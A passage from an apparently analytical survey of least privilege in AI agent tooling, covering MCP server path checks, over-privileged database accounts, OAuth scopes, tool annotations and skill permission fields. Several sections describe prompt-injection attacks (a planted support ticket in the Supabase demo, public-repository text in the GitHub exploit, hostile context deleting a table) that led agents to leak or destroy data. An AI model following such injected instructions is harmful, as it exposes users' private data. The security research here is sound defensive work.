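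Both fixes reduce what an attacker can reach through the tools, but not what the server process itself can access. A fully updated Git server that runs without a sandbox can still read every file in the user's account, so another missing check would expose the same files. The sandbox in the third run blocked the outside read without any change to the server's code.

The git_add case also shows that simple operation counts can miss file access. GitPython read the file, and the server's own code only passed along a list of names. A scan that skips third-party libraries, as Li and colleagues' does, would probably find no file operation in the server's code.

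### From 21,097 listings to 150 confirmed cases

Huang and colleagues' figures count several different things:

| Stage | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued from nine registries | 21,097 | listings |
| Selected for a launch test | 7,222 | local open-source servers |
| Sorted by function and file access | 4,806 | servers |
| File access but no file-system label | 787 | servers |
| Code analysis returned a result | 4,292 | servers |
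| Code analysis flagged a possible flaw | 2,818 | servers |
| Possible flaws in those servers | 10,304 | places in the code |
| Confirmed by the three runs | 150 | pairs of a tool and an inferred boundary |
| Selected for reporting to maintainers | 13 | reports |

The headline figure of 16.4% is 787 divided by 4,806. A language model assigned each server one or more functional categories and noted whether its tools appeared to handle files. The 787 are servers whose tools appeared to handle files but which were not categorised as file-system servers. Many may have a good reason to access files, such as a memory server that saves its notes to disk. Huang and colleagues treat the figure as a coarse screening signal, and they have no independently labelled sample to check it against. The figure also leaves out file-system servers that have more access than they need.

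The 150 confirmed cases don't mean that about 3% of the 4,806 servers have a confirmed flaw, because a server with five vulnerable tools can contribute five cases. The tests also covered only suspected flaws that belonged to a callable tool, involved a path the caller could set, seemed likely to return file contents, and would run on the test machine. Selecting cases this way, rather than at random, should raise the success rate among the cases tested.

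Other parts of the design make the count too low. The system had to install and start each server, which worked for 86% of Python servers but only 12% of Rust servers. One registry, PulseMCP, supplied 84% of the servers that started. The tests also focused on reading files, so they would usually miss a tool that can overwrite or delete files outside its boundary. In a separate test, a server called mcp-architect wrote a file outside its storage folder, and the sandbox blocked the same write. The 150 cases are good evidence that the problem occurs in real software, provided the boundaries are right, but they don't show how common it is across all servers.

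The larger uncertainty is whether the inferred boundaries are correct. The third run would succeed even if a boundary were far too narrow, because the testers place the fake file outside the boundary and then apply a sandbox that enforces the same boundary. Huang and colleagues report precision of 99.5% and 95.3% for two of their classifiers, but those figures measure how well the system sorts tools and code findings, not whether the boundaries are correct.

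The reliability of a confirmed case depends on the source of its boundary. Huang and colleagues rank explicit launch settings, documented root folders and the developer's own path checks as strong evidence, and a tool's name as weak evidence. Of the 13 findings they reported to maintainers, 11 are based on something specific in the code or configuration, such as a path check or a storage folder, and two are based on what the tool's description implies. They call all 13 "security advisories" in the abstract, although fixes or official identifiers were still pending for most.

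### The missing path check

Many of these flaws arise because each author has to write their own path check. The check must work out where a path really leads, including through links to other folders, and confirm that the destination is inside the allowed folder. This is easy to get wrong. For example, the official Filesystem server's check compared only the beginning of the path as text, so it accepted neighbouring folders whose names began with the allowed folder's name.

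According to Huang and colleagues, the TypeScript development kit has no built-in function for this check. The kit does validate arguments against the schema that the tool's author writes. In the kit's example, a weather tool requires a two-letter state code and rejects "California". A schema that requires only text will accept any path, including the path to a private key.

The Python kit has more path protection built in. Model Context Protocol's *URI templates and path safety* documents the function safe_join, which resolves a path and raises an error if it leaves the chosen folder. The kit also rejects suspicious paths by default. But the documentation describes these protections for resources, data that a host application reads by address. A tool such as git_add receives its paths as ordinary arguments, so its author has to know about safe_join and call it.

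Huang and colleagues blame the missing TypeScript function for the many faulty home-made checks in servers that run on Node, the usual platform for TypeScript. Node servers account for 57% to 63% of the findings in each category of faulty check, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because they also account for 54.3% of all findings. Python servers account for 53.8% of the findings where the check is missing. The Python function may be newer than many of the servers studied, and Huang and colleagues didn't test whether developers who had it made fewer mistakes.

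Missing checks may matter more in practice than the code analysis suggests. Faulty checks make up 61.6% of the 10,304 findings in the code, but only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases involved getting past an explicit check. The filters could explain part of the difference, since some faulty-check findings concern web addresses and would never return a local file. Even so, a standard function that tools applied to path arguments by default would probably prevent more of the confirmed flaws than better advice on writing checks by hand. The function would protect only against honest mistakes, because a malicious server could leave it out.

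## Database accounts, API tokens and OAuth scopes

Many tool servers hold a credential for a database or an online service. Nearly half of the 200 servers in Zhang and colleagues' sample use an API token. A sandbox or a path check can keep a server away from files it doesn't need, but neither limits what the server can do in the database or service once it has logged in.

A database tool server usually logs in once and sends every query under the same account. The database checks whether the account may perform each operation, but it has no information about which program is using the account or what that program is for.

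In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues gave a reporting server, which only needed to read data, a database account with administrative privileges. An ordinary reporting query worked as expected. Hostile text in the agent's context then led the agent to choose an administrative operation, which deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The audit log recorded the deletion as an authorised operation by a valid account.

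A reporting server and a maintenance server need very different access, but if they share a database account, the reporting server can do everything the maintenance server can.

### What setup instructions ask for

To find out how often servers request more database access than they need, Ma and colleagues started with 10,862 server records from two public collections. They identified 272 servers that use SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, and obtained the code of 254. They compared setup instructions with code using three levels of access: READONLY, WRITE and ADMIN. ADMIN covers changing the database's structure, managing its accounts, and unrestricted access.

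The instructions asked for a higher class than the code used in 207 of the 254 servers, or 81.5%. Forty-seven servers explicitly asked for root, superuser or all privileges, which amount to full control of the database. Of those 47, 31 contain only SELECT and INSERT, the commands for reading rows and adding new ones. One server recommends a superuser account although its code only reads three tables of metadata. (By coincidence, 47 is also the number of servers that did not ask for too high a class, but that is a different group.)

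The 81.5% includes very different degrees of excess privilege. At most 47 of the 207 servers explicitly requested full control, so at least 160 requested less, which could be as mild as write access for a server that only reads. The 31 servers are the most worrying, because code that reads and adds rows doesn't need permission to delete tables or create accounts.

The WRITE class also hides some excess privilege, since a server that only adds rows passes the test even if its account can delete every row in the database. The study didn't examine live deployments, so it can't show how many users follow the instructions.

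The comparison leaves out queries that exist only at runtime, so the inferred class could be too low for some servers. In a later experiment, Ma and colleagues got 123 of the servers running, limited each to the lowest class that covered its code, and used its tools. The legitimate operations they tried still worked, which suggests that the inferred classes were not too low for those operations.

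Ma and colleagues also found database credentials written into the published code of 46 servers (18.1%). These included 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings, which combine the database's address with the login details. One server used a built-in root password if the user hadn't set one. Publishing a password is a separate fault from giving an account broad access, but it is more dangerous when the account has broad access, because anyone who finds the password gets all of that access.

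### Limiting the account or the process

The obvious remedy is to give each server its own database account with only the permissions it needs. Ma and colleagues accept that this is a strong alternative to their own proposal. It needs no new software, and the database can restrict an account to particular tables or rows. The difficulty is the administrative work of deciding what each server needs, creating its account and keeping it up to date. Many servers accept whatever connection string the user already has, and some setup guides recommend a service key with broad permissions.

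Ma and colleagues' system, MAP, leaves the account alone and limits the server process. An administrator assigns each server a ceiling, the highest class of operation it may perform. MAP runs inside the Linux kernel, where it can identify the process that is sending a query. It reads the query's first keyword and assigns a class:

| Class | SQL commands | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| READONLY | SELECT | Reads rows |
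| WRITE | INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE | Adds, changes or removes rows |
| ADMIN | CREATE, DROP, ALTER, TRUNCATE | Creates, deletes, restructures or empties tables |

If P(p) is the ceiling of process p and C(m) is the class of query m, the rule is

allow(p, m) if and only if C(m) ⪯ P(p),

with the classes in the order READONLY ≺ WRITE ≺ ADMIN. The formula in the paper has the strict sign ≺ where this one has ⪯. That must be a slip, because a strict rule would stop a READONLY server from reading anything. The paper's algorithm and its table of decisions both allow an operation whose class equals the ceiling.

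The database still applies its own checks afterwards, so a server can perform only the operations that both its ceiling and its account permit. When Ma and colleagues repeated their attack on the reporting server with a READONLY ceiling, the report still worked, but the command to delete the table failed before it reached the database.

In tests of the eight commands in the table under each of the three ceilings, MAP made the right decision in all 24 combinations. It also classified 2,000 test queries without an error. Of the 47 real servers that requested full control, 33 could run queries in the test environment. Twenty-two needed only a WRITE ceiling. The other 11 contained administrative operations and received an ADMIN ceiling, which blocks nothing.

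Judging a query by its first keyword is fast but can misclassify it. In PostgreSQL, a query that begins with SELECT can call a function that changes data, and the 24 combinations don't cover this case. MAP also treats any unfamiliar keyword as ADMIN, so it would block a harmless read that begins with WITH. It lets messages through unchecked if it can't decode their format. The design also assumes that the tool server and the database run on the same machine, which excludes the common setup where a server on a laptop connects to a hosted database.

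MAP added 28 microseconds to the mean time per query, an increase of 4.4%. The 99th-percentile time rose more, by 725 microseconds, or 39.6%. Median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries per second. If the queries ran one after another, that fall would mean about 111 extra microseconds per query, four times the mean increase in the latency test. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Neither delay should matter much to a person using an agent, because a language model takes far longer to write a query. The lower throughput could matter on a busy server with many users.

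A minimal account is the better remedy where someone can create one. A READONLY ceiling still lets a server read every table its account can read, while a minimal account can restrict the server to one table. MAP makes more sense when several servers already share an account that is hard to split, or as a second barrier in case the account is misconfigured.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases to app developers, publishes a tool server that lets agents work on those databases. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an outsider could use this server to extract private data. In their scenario, quoted in Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a developer asks the agent in the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent's database account, service_role, bypasses the row-level security rules that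 decide which rows each user may see.

Customers write the support tickets, so an attacker can pose as one and put instructions for the agent in a ticket. In the demonstration, the agent followed such instructions, fetching private data from elsewhere in the database and writing it into a field the attacker could read. The agent acted as a confused deputy, using its own access to get data the attacker had no right to see.

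Listing the latest tickets requires only read access to the tickets. The attack also needed read access to the private data and write access to the field the attacker could see, and removing either would have stopped it. Removing read access to the private data is safer. If the agent loses only write access, the private data still enters the model's context, and the agent might send it out through another tool.

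Supabase acknowledges in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that connecting an agent to a live production database without further safeguards can expose data. It says no customer had reported a leak through MCP, so the weakness had been demonstrated but no theft was known. The company also says that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but concedes that the server ran "at a higher privilege" in this case. Both statements can be true because the database enforces its rules and the rules exempt service_role, so a developer who relied on them to protect customers' data would not have been protected in this case.

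Supabase had already tried to make the agent resist such instructions. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands found in the data, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. The company concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it.

Supabase's main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, and to use a development copy or anonymised records instead. This limits the damage even if the agent's account has full control of the database, because the database contains nothing worth stealing. The advice is sound, but it may not reach the people at greatest risk. The company acknowledges that many developers who build apps alone with AI tools work directly on their production databases.

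Users can also narrow the server's access through its settings. Supabase recommends in its documentation that users restrict the server to a single project and make it read-only. In read-only mode, SQL runs under a database user that can only read, so the database itself enforces the limit. Another setting controls which groups of tools the agent gets.

All of these settings are part of the URL that the user gives the host application. The URL from Supabase's dashboard includes the two recommended restrictions. The documentation also gives a basic URL with neither, and a user who copies it gives the server write access to every project in the organisation. Even the restricted URL lets the agent read all the data in the chosen project, which is more than it needs to list support tickets.

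### Two consents for one remote server

Many remote servers are a front end to another company's service, and the user then has to approve access twice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, give the example of a server for the note-taking service Notion. Under the OAuth procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), connecting to such a server goes roughly like this:

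1. The host application sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the location of its authorization server and, ideally, the scopes the request needs.
2. The host application identifies itself to the authorization server and opens a browser window.
3. The user signs in and allows the host application to use the tool server.
4. The tool server sends the browser on to Notion, where the user allows the tool server to use their notes. Notion issues a token to the tool server.
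5. The authorization server gives the host application a one-time code, and the host application exchanges it for an access token.
6. The host application attaches its token to every later request. The tool server checks that token, then uses the Notion token to read or change the notes.

Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested closely, 81 included a second authorization like the one in step 4.

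The user has now made two grants. The host application holds a token for the tool server, and the tool server holds a token for Notion. MCP forbids the tool server from accepting a token meant for another service or passing the host application's token on to Notion. Revoking the first token doesn't by itself revoke the second.

The second token matters more for least privilege because it limits what the tool server can do to the user's notes. Suppose the user grants the host application read access in step 3, but the tool server requests full access from Notion in step 4. Notion will then accept changes from the tool server, and only the tool server's own code can restrict the agent to reading. That code may have a bug, and a malicious server can ignore the restriction.

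The protocol's security guidance says a go-between server must list the scopes it is requesting from the outside service on its own consent page, so the user can see the broader request before approving anything. It also warns servers against relying on a token's scopes without doing their own authorization checks. Both measures help when the server is honest, but a user who doesn't trust the server has to read the outside service's consent page and refuse if the requested access is too broad.

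### Asking for more scopes when needed

Under the current specification, host applications should request only the scopes they need for the intended operation, but a general-purpose host application usually lacks the information to identify them. For example, a chat program can't be expected to determine which of a payment company's twelve scopes it needs to look up an invoice.

The specification therefore has the server indicate which scopes to request. If the server's first refusal lists scopes, the host application should request those. If it doesn't, the host application should request every scope in the server's published list of supported scopes. If the server hasn't published a list, the host application leaves the scope parameter out of its request.

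The second case is risky. The published list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, but it is named "scopes_supported", so an author could easily list everything. The security guidance includes this among its common mistakes. Every host application that falls back on the list would then ask for full access by default. The guidance's justification for the fallback is that the authorization server and the user can still decide what to grant on the consent page. This is reasonable if the page lets the user untick individual scopes, but much weaker if the user can only accept the whole list or cancel.

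When the agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse and list the missing scopes. The host application then asks the user to approve a larger set and retries the request. The specification calls this step-up authorization. In its example, the host application starts with read permission for files, and the server requests write permission when the agent first tries to change one.

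This is a good fit for least privilege on the first day, but the token only grows. The host application should request the new scopes together with all those it requested before. If a series of operations needs the sets of scopes R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, the token ends up with

R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ,

although the latest operation needs only Rₙ. A user who approves one edit in March may have an agent that can still edit files in June, when it is only reading them.

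If each new token covered only the latest operation, an agent that alternated between reading and writing would interrupt the user every time it switched. Keeping the old scopes avoids this. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the instruction to keep earlier scopes among the July revision's clarifications, and connects it with agents that work for long periods and need more permissions as they go. For such agents, letting rarely used scopes expire might be a sensible compromise, though the user would occasionally see an extra prompt.

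Servers face a similar trade-off when they list the missing scopes. A server may request only what the operation needs, but the security guidance recommends adding related scopes that users commonly need together, and permits adding scopes the server is likely to need soon. It also warns against bundling unrelated permissions to avoid future prompts. Scopes likely to be needed soon are hard to distinguish from scopes requested just in case, and each server's author decides which to include.

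Step-up authorization also depends on the host application. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a Cursor user reported that the editor offered no way to approve a further scope during a session, so the user had to log out completely and go through consent again. This is a single bug report about one version, and Cursor may have fixed the problem since. But if host applications handle step-up badly, a server that requests every scope at the start will seem to work better than one that follows the specification.

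Even a well-chosen set of scopes may be too broad for a particular task. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack much like the Supabase one, carried out through GitHub. The agent had access to a user's public and private repositories, and text that an outsider had posted in a public repository led it to copy private information into public view. The user may well have needed the agent to have access to both kinds of repository over a week's work, but it didn't need access to the private ones to read a public repository's bug reports.

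A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, but the user would have needed another token for private work. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that lets the agent use only one repository per session. This brings the agent's access closer to what each task needs, but it blocks legitimate work across repositories. Invariant Labs sells software that applies such rules, so it has an interest in finding ordinary tokens inadequate.

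### Missing logins and excessive scopes

Missing authentication and excess access are separate faults, because authentication determines who can use a server and scope determines what they can do with it. A public weather server without a login may have no excess access, and a secure login does not prevent a server from holding a token for every document in a company. The two faults are most dangerous together, because anyone who connects can then use the server's powerful credential.

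In their May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues measured the first fault. They searched two indexes of internet-connected machines, found 28,715 candidate addresses, and confirmed 7,973 live remote MCP servers. When two researchers checked a random sample of 100, only one turned out not to be a real MCP server. The logins varied widely:

| Login | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
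| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues examined some of the 40.55% of servers without a login and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses in a company's internal customer database. The researchers looked at only a selection, so it is unknown how many of the other servers expose something valuable.

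*Exposed by Design*, from August 2026, found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. The study sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, which is misleading because they include servers with a fixed token or an API key. By the same definition, 69.55% of Zhou and colleagues' servers lacked OAuth. *Exposed by Design* also reports that 106 of 464 servers in one scan, or 23%, let anyone call their tools without a credential, but it gives no such figure for any other scan.

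The study's selection of servers also pushes the 91.8% upward. It confirmed 640 servers but left 226 out of the audit because they rejected every test request, had gone offline or sent malformed replies. If all 226 used OAuth, the share without it would drop to 59%, and if none did, it would rise to 95%. The 640 also exclude servers that demanded a login during the first handshake, so the true share on the internet could be lower still. Zhou and colleagues' sample is much larger and separates the kinds of login, so it is the better guide.

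More worryingly, the 640 servers in *Exposed by Design* offered 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no login. The study identified many of them by their names and descriptions, so some may do less than described or run in a sandbox where the commands can do little harm. A tool that runs any command for any caller gives a stranger all the access of the account it runs under.

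OAuth logins can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each. In 114 of them, anyone could register an application with any return address. An attacker could then send a user a deceptive link and, if the user approved the request, receive the code that grants the user's access. In 72 servers, the consent page didn't show the return address, so even an attentive user had little chance of noticing the attack.

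"Every one" applies only to those 119 servers, 5% of the OAuth servers in the study. Zhou and colleagues chose them from servers that allow automatic registration, the feature with the most common flaw, and dropped those they couldn't test. OAuth servers that require an administrator to approve each application may do considerably better.

These flaws affect whether an attacker can obtain a token. The damage afterwards depends on the token's scopes, and neither study measured how broad those were. The 30.45% of servers that use OAuth could be requesting anything from minimal scopes to full access. A fixed API key may also be narrow, since some services let users restrict a key when they create it. The database study is better evidence of excessive access, but it covers only SQL databases.

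The specification recommends, but does not require, that a server list the scopes an operation needs when a token lacks them, which could make scope breadth easier to measure. If a server does this, an auditor with a test account could start with a minimal token, try each tool, and record the scopes listed in each refusal. Comparing that record with the scopes the server requests at first login would give an estimate of the excess. The record would still reflect the server author's view of what each tool needs, and a server that listed every scope in every refusal would appear to have no excess.

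## What servers and skills declare about their permissions

A service that receives a token with limited scope can refuse requests outside that scope. Tool servers and skills also come with declarations from their own authors, but most of these don't limit access. They mainly affect when the host application asks the user for approval.

### Tool annotations

Since the March 2025 revision of MCP, a server's author has been able to attach annotations to each tool. In a March 2026 blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the four that concern a tool's behaviour. Each is a yes-or-no hint:

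| Hint | Question | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it interact with outside parties? | Yes |

The defaults treat a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data and reach external systems. Many servers have no annotations, and host applications differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

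Host applications most often use these hints to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt. They might run a read-only tool without asking, and show a warning before a destructive one. The tools page of the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends always having a human in the loop, so a host application needs good reason to trust a server before it skips a prompt because of a hint. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that, in practice, most host applications trust a server simply because the user installed it.

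MCP has no mechanism for checking the hints. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files when the agent calls it. When the maintainers were reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host application could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that host applications should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, require host applications to distrust hints by default, and let each application decide how much weight to give them.

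Even an accurate hint is little help in judging least privilege, because it describes a kind of effect without naming any files, addresses or credentials. The author of the invented history-summarising server could truthfully mark its tool as read-only whether the server process can read just the project folder or the whole home directory.

A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The Supabase and GitHub attacks both relied on this combination. Users often connect several servers in one session, so the author of one server can't know whether the session has all three. A host application could use openWorldHint to detect some risky combinations, but as of March 2026, no host application let users filter tools by annotation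 or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

### The allowed-tools field

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines six fields for the header of a SKILL.md file. The closest to a permission list is allowed-tools, an optional list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". An entry can name a whole tool, such as Read, or cover only certain shell commands, such as those that begin with "git". The specification labels the field experimental and warns that agents may support it differently. Willison (2025) described the format as a whole as "quite heavily under-specified".

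The name suggests a complete list of the tools a skill may use. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the field only removes confirmation prompts. The agent can use the listed tools without asking, and it can still call every other tool under the user's normal permission settings. Let T be the set of tools the agent can call, U the tools in T that it can already use without asking, and P the tools in T that the skill pre-approves. While the pre-approval lasts,

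tools the agent can call = T

tools it can call without asking = U ∪ P.

Adding an entry to the list can pre-approve more tool calls, but it never restricts which tools the skill can use. A skill that lists nothing can use the same tools as one that lists everything, though its user will see more prompts. The pre-approval ends when the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the agent's context. Invoking the skill again renews the pre-approval.

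A permission entry that looks narrow can still allow a lot. Anthropic's documentation includes a chart-drawing skill that pre-approves a single bundled script. The agent can run only that script without asking, but the script can contain any code, and without a sandbox, that code runs with the user's access.

The skill's author writes the list of pre-approved tools, and the standard's official validator checks only that the header is valid and follows the naming rules. Claude Code also applies the list when it runs non-interactively in a project folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill "can grant itself broad tool access" and advises users to read the list before running Claude Code in a repository that contains skills. An organisation can use managed settings to make Claude Code ignore these pre-approvals.

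Claude Code's disallowed-tools field does restrict the agent. It removes the tools it names while the skill is active, until the user's next message. An author might use it to block tools that an unattended agent should never call. The field isn't part of the open standard, and Anthropic's web application, claude.ai, rejects uploaded skills that include it.

The restriction is also easy to lose by accident. Claude Code ignores a misspelt field name without reporting an error, and if it can't parse the header, it loads the skill with no fields set. Such a mistake is safe with allowed-tools, because the permission prompts stay in place, but with disallowed-tools it leaves the agent with tools that the author meant to remove.

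### ChatGPT plugins and GPT Actions

The declarations in OpenAI's earlier add-ons were more binding. The developer of a ChatGPT plugin published a manifest with a description for users, another for the model, the login method, and a link to a machine-readable list of operations and their inputs. GPT Actions, which OpenAI introduced in late 2023 along with custom versions of ChatGPT, used the same kind of list. The builder could mark an operation as consequential, and ChatGPT would then ask the user before every call. If the builder didn't mark an operation either way, ChatGPT treated simple retrievals as harmless and everything else as consequential.

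The list limited what the model could request from the provider, but not what the provider did with the data afterwards. For that, users had to rely on the privacy policy. OpenAI required builders of public GPTs with Actions to link to one, but ChatGPT had no way to enforce it on someone else's servers.

A remote MCP server has much the same arrangement as a plugin. The list of tools limits a local server much less, because the server's process can act without a tool call.

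### What skills can do and what they declare

In a study from October 2026, Pandey and colleagues measured how skill authors use allowed-tools. They scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. A language model read every file in each skill and recorded the capabilities for which it found evidence:

| Capability | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
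| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Using credentials | 13% |

Seven in ten listings had at least one capability that the study classes as elevated. The model found both credential access and network access in 397 listings (6%), which together could allow a password to be sent off the machine.

These figures describe the permissions that a skill's text and code appear to use, but the agent's session may allow far more. A skill that can run shell commands can usually read files too, even if the model detected no sign that it does.

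Pandey and colleagues also ran nearly every skill once in a sandbox and recorded shell commands in 518 listings, about 8%. This is compatible with the 50% figure, since one session uses only a small part of most skills. But it doesn't confirm that figure, because the agent may have been running shell commands regardless of the skill. In a smaller group that had control runs, shell commands appeared in every control.

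Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header (12.7%) had any tools listed in allowed-tools. Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with the capabilities the model had found, using the five capability classes that both could express. They left out credentials and environment variables because allowed-tools has no terms for them.

| Result | Listings | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Understates only | 300 | 39% |
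| Overstates only | 147 | 19% |
| Understates one class and overstates another | 157 | 20% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

In total, 457 lists (59%) understate what the skill can do in at least one class, and 304 (39%) overstate it. The most common omissions were shell commands and network access, and the most common overstatement was file reading that the skill didn't appear to use.

The 59% figure combines two marketplaces with very different rates. On ClawHub, 88% of the 388 lists understate the skill, compared with 31% of the 382 on skillsmp. The combined figure is near the midpoint of these rates only because the two groups are almost the same size, so it is a poor estimate for skills in general.

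### Why skill authors leave things out

Stowaway found that the usual error in Android apps was requesting permissions they didn't need. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between Android apps and skills to enforcement, since an Android app couldn't use a permission it hadn't requested. A developer who left out a necessary permission would see a feature fail and add the permission, while an unnecessary one caused no visible problem and could stay in the app for years. A skill author gets no such warning, because the agent can still call a tool that the skill's list leaves out.

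"Understates" is also slightly unfair. The specification defines allowed-tools as a list of pre-approved tools, so an author who wants the user to confirm every shell command should leave the shell out. The study counts that as understating, although it is better for least privilege than a complete list. The omission is harmful when a user or reviewer mistakes allowed-tools for a full list of the tools the skill uses and concludes that the skill never runs commands.

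An overstated list is worse because it changes what the agent can do without asking. Suppose a skill that only reformats text pre-approves shell commands. If hostile text in a document leads the agent to run a command during that turn, the user won't see an approval prompt, where they might have stopped it. The 304 overstated lists each pre-approve at least one class of access that the skill doesn't appear to use. Probably not all of them make a practical difference, because the most common surplus is file reading, which some host applications may already allow without a prompt.

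All of these comparisons depend on the model's labels. Pandey and colleagues had no external ground truth for the labels, and their human reviewers looked for missed or mistaken verdicts of malice, so their review doesn't establish how accurate the capability labels are. If the model wrongly decides that a skill uses the shell, an accurate list will look understated. The count of 770 lists is more dependable because it only requires checking whether the field is filled in.

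The sample isn't representative of either marketplace. Pandey and colleagues drew it from the middle of the popularity range, leaving out the most popular skills and the unused ones. They measured popularity by stars on skillsmp and downloads on ClawHub. One publisher accounts for 266 of the listings.

The researchers also have an interest in the results. Three of the five work at Metano Labs, which builds and operates the scanner. The company hasn't published the scanned skills or the model's full instructions, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

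### Descriptions and behaviour in 49,943 skills

Most skills leave allowed-tools empty, but every skill has a description. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026), written by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the descriptions and header fields of 49,943 skills with their behaviour. The skills came from the registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

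Their system sorts what a skill declares and what it does into the same 29 capabilities, such as reading project files or transmitting credentials. Code analysers examine the scripts, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, interprets the prose. If D is the set of declared capabilities and A the set found in the code and instructions, there are two kinds of mismatch:

undeclared capabilities = A − D

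unused declarations = D − A.

Wu, Li and Liu report that 80.0% of the skills have at least one mismatch. For this figure, they count skills with the same name once and include only mismatches that a later step could sort into groups. If they count every skill and every mismatch, the figure is 91.0%.

A mismatch can be trivial or serious. Data compression is one of the 29 capabilities, so a skill that unpacks a zip file without mentioning it could count as a mismatch. A presentation-editing skill from a separate collection of malicious samples declared only file access, but one concealed line of code gave an outside machine a command shell.

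The system found 135,187 undeclared capabilities and 115,519 unused declarations. However, 72,042 of the unused declarations come from skills that contain no code, where the system has only prose to analyze. Skills with code have 93,744 undeclared capabilities and 43,477 unused declarations, a ratio of more than two to one. Declaring too little is therefore the more common error here too, at least where the evidence is better.

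Wu, Li and Liu call unused declarations the more direct violation of least privilege. That is right when a declaration also grants a permission. For example, an unneeded entry in allowed-tools lets a skill use that tool without a prompt. But a skill gets no extra access when its description lists a feature it doesn't have. Many unused declarations are probably inaccurate documentation.

Accuracy checks gave mixed results. Two people, one of them an author, reviewed 150 mismatches, and both reached a definite answer on 122. The evidence supported the claimed capability in 88% to 98% of these, depending on how their disagreements are counted. If all the undecided cases were errors, the low end would fall to 71%. Two language models from other developers reviewed a different sample and upheld only 61% of the claimed capabilities. Skills average five mismatches each, so the share of flagged skills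 with at least one real mismatch could be higher. The human reviewers judged only whether a skill had the capability, not whether its description failed to mention it.

Wu, Li and Liu also tried to separate carelessness from malice. Their system attributes 81.1% of the mismatches it classified to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. Both percentages are rough because the human review didn't cover the intent labels. The first is high partly because the system's rules treat most unused declarations as oversight. Nearly all the concern is about undeclared capabilities, and the grouped data contain 99,202 of them. If every mismatch labelled hostile were an undeclared capability, about 31% of undeclared capabilities would carry that label.

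### Proposals for new permission fields

Skill authors currently have no structured way to declare that a skill needs a password or an environment variable. They can mention network access or required software in the specification's compatibility field, but that field is optional free text, which a program can't reliably compare with the skill's code.

Pandey and colleagues list four proposals in the Agent Skills standard's public repository that would add fields for credentials, capabilities, environment access and required permissions. All four were still open in late August 2026, although the project had locked the discussion of required permissions in March. None of the proposed fields is in the specification.

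A credentials field would help reviewers even if nothing enforced it, because they could compare a specific claim with the skill's code. Authors may not fill it in, given that 87% leave allowed-tools empty. But that figure may be a poor guide, because the main benefit of filling in allowed-tools is fewer prompts. Authors might take a credentials field more seriously, especially if marketplaces required it.

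In March 2026, the MCP project listed five proposals for new annotations or related features, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for labelling how trusted and how sensitive data is. There are six according to the charter of its working group on annotations. Pandey and colleagues cite a further proposal, for a manifest of the authorization each tool requires.

The MCP maintainers suggest asking whether a proposed annotation is a hint, which is still useful if some servers get it wrong, or a contract, which is useful only if it is true. For a contract, they want the guarantee to come from the authorization system or the software that runs the tool.

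By this test, a required-permissions field for skills is mostly a contract. Honest declarations would make review easier, but a user who installs a skill because it declares no network access needs that to be true, and a malicious author has a strong incentive to lie. The declaration would protect that user only if the host application or a sandbox blocked network access for any skill that hadn't declared it.

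## Skills that do more than the task needs

A required-permissions field could record that a skill sends reports to an outside address, but not whether the skill should send one now, because that depends on what the user has just asked for.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a skill that analyses code repositories. It collects details of the user's computer and uploads its report to a configured address. Both actions are fine if the user wants the computer's setup taken into account and the report uploaded, but excessive if the user only wants a local summary of risky recent changes.

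Let N_p be the access that request p needs. The skill's whole job then needs

N = ⋃ N_p,

the union over all the requests the skill is meant to serve. Uploading belongs to N as soon as one proper request calls for it, so an audit against the whole job would always accept it.

### The deep-work skill

SkillScope (Wu et al., ACM CCS 2026) tests skills against individual requests. The paper's main example is a real skill called "deep-work", which logs the user's focused work sessions and draws a heatmap of them.

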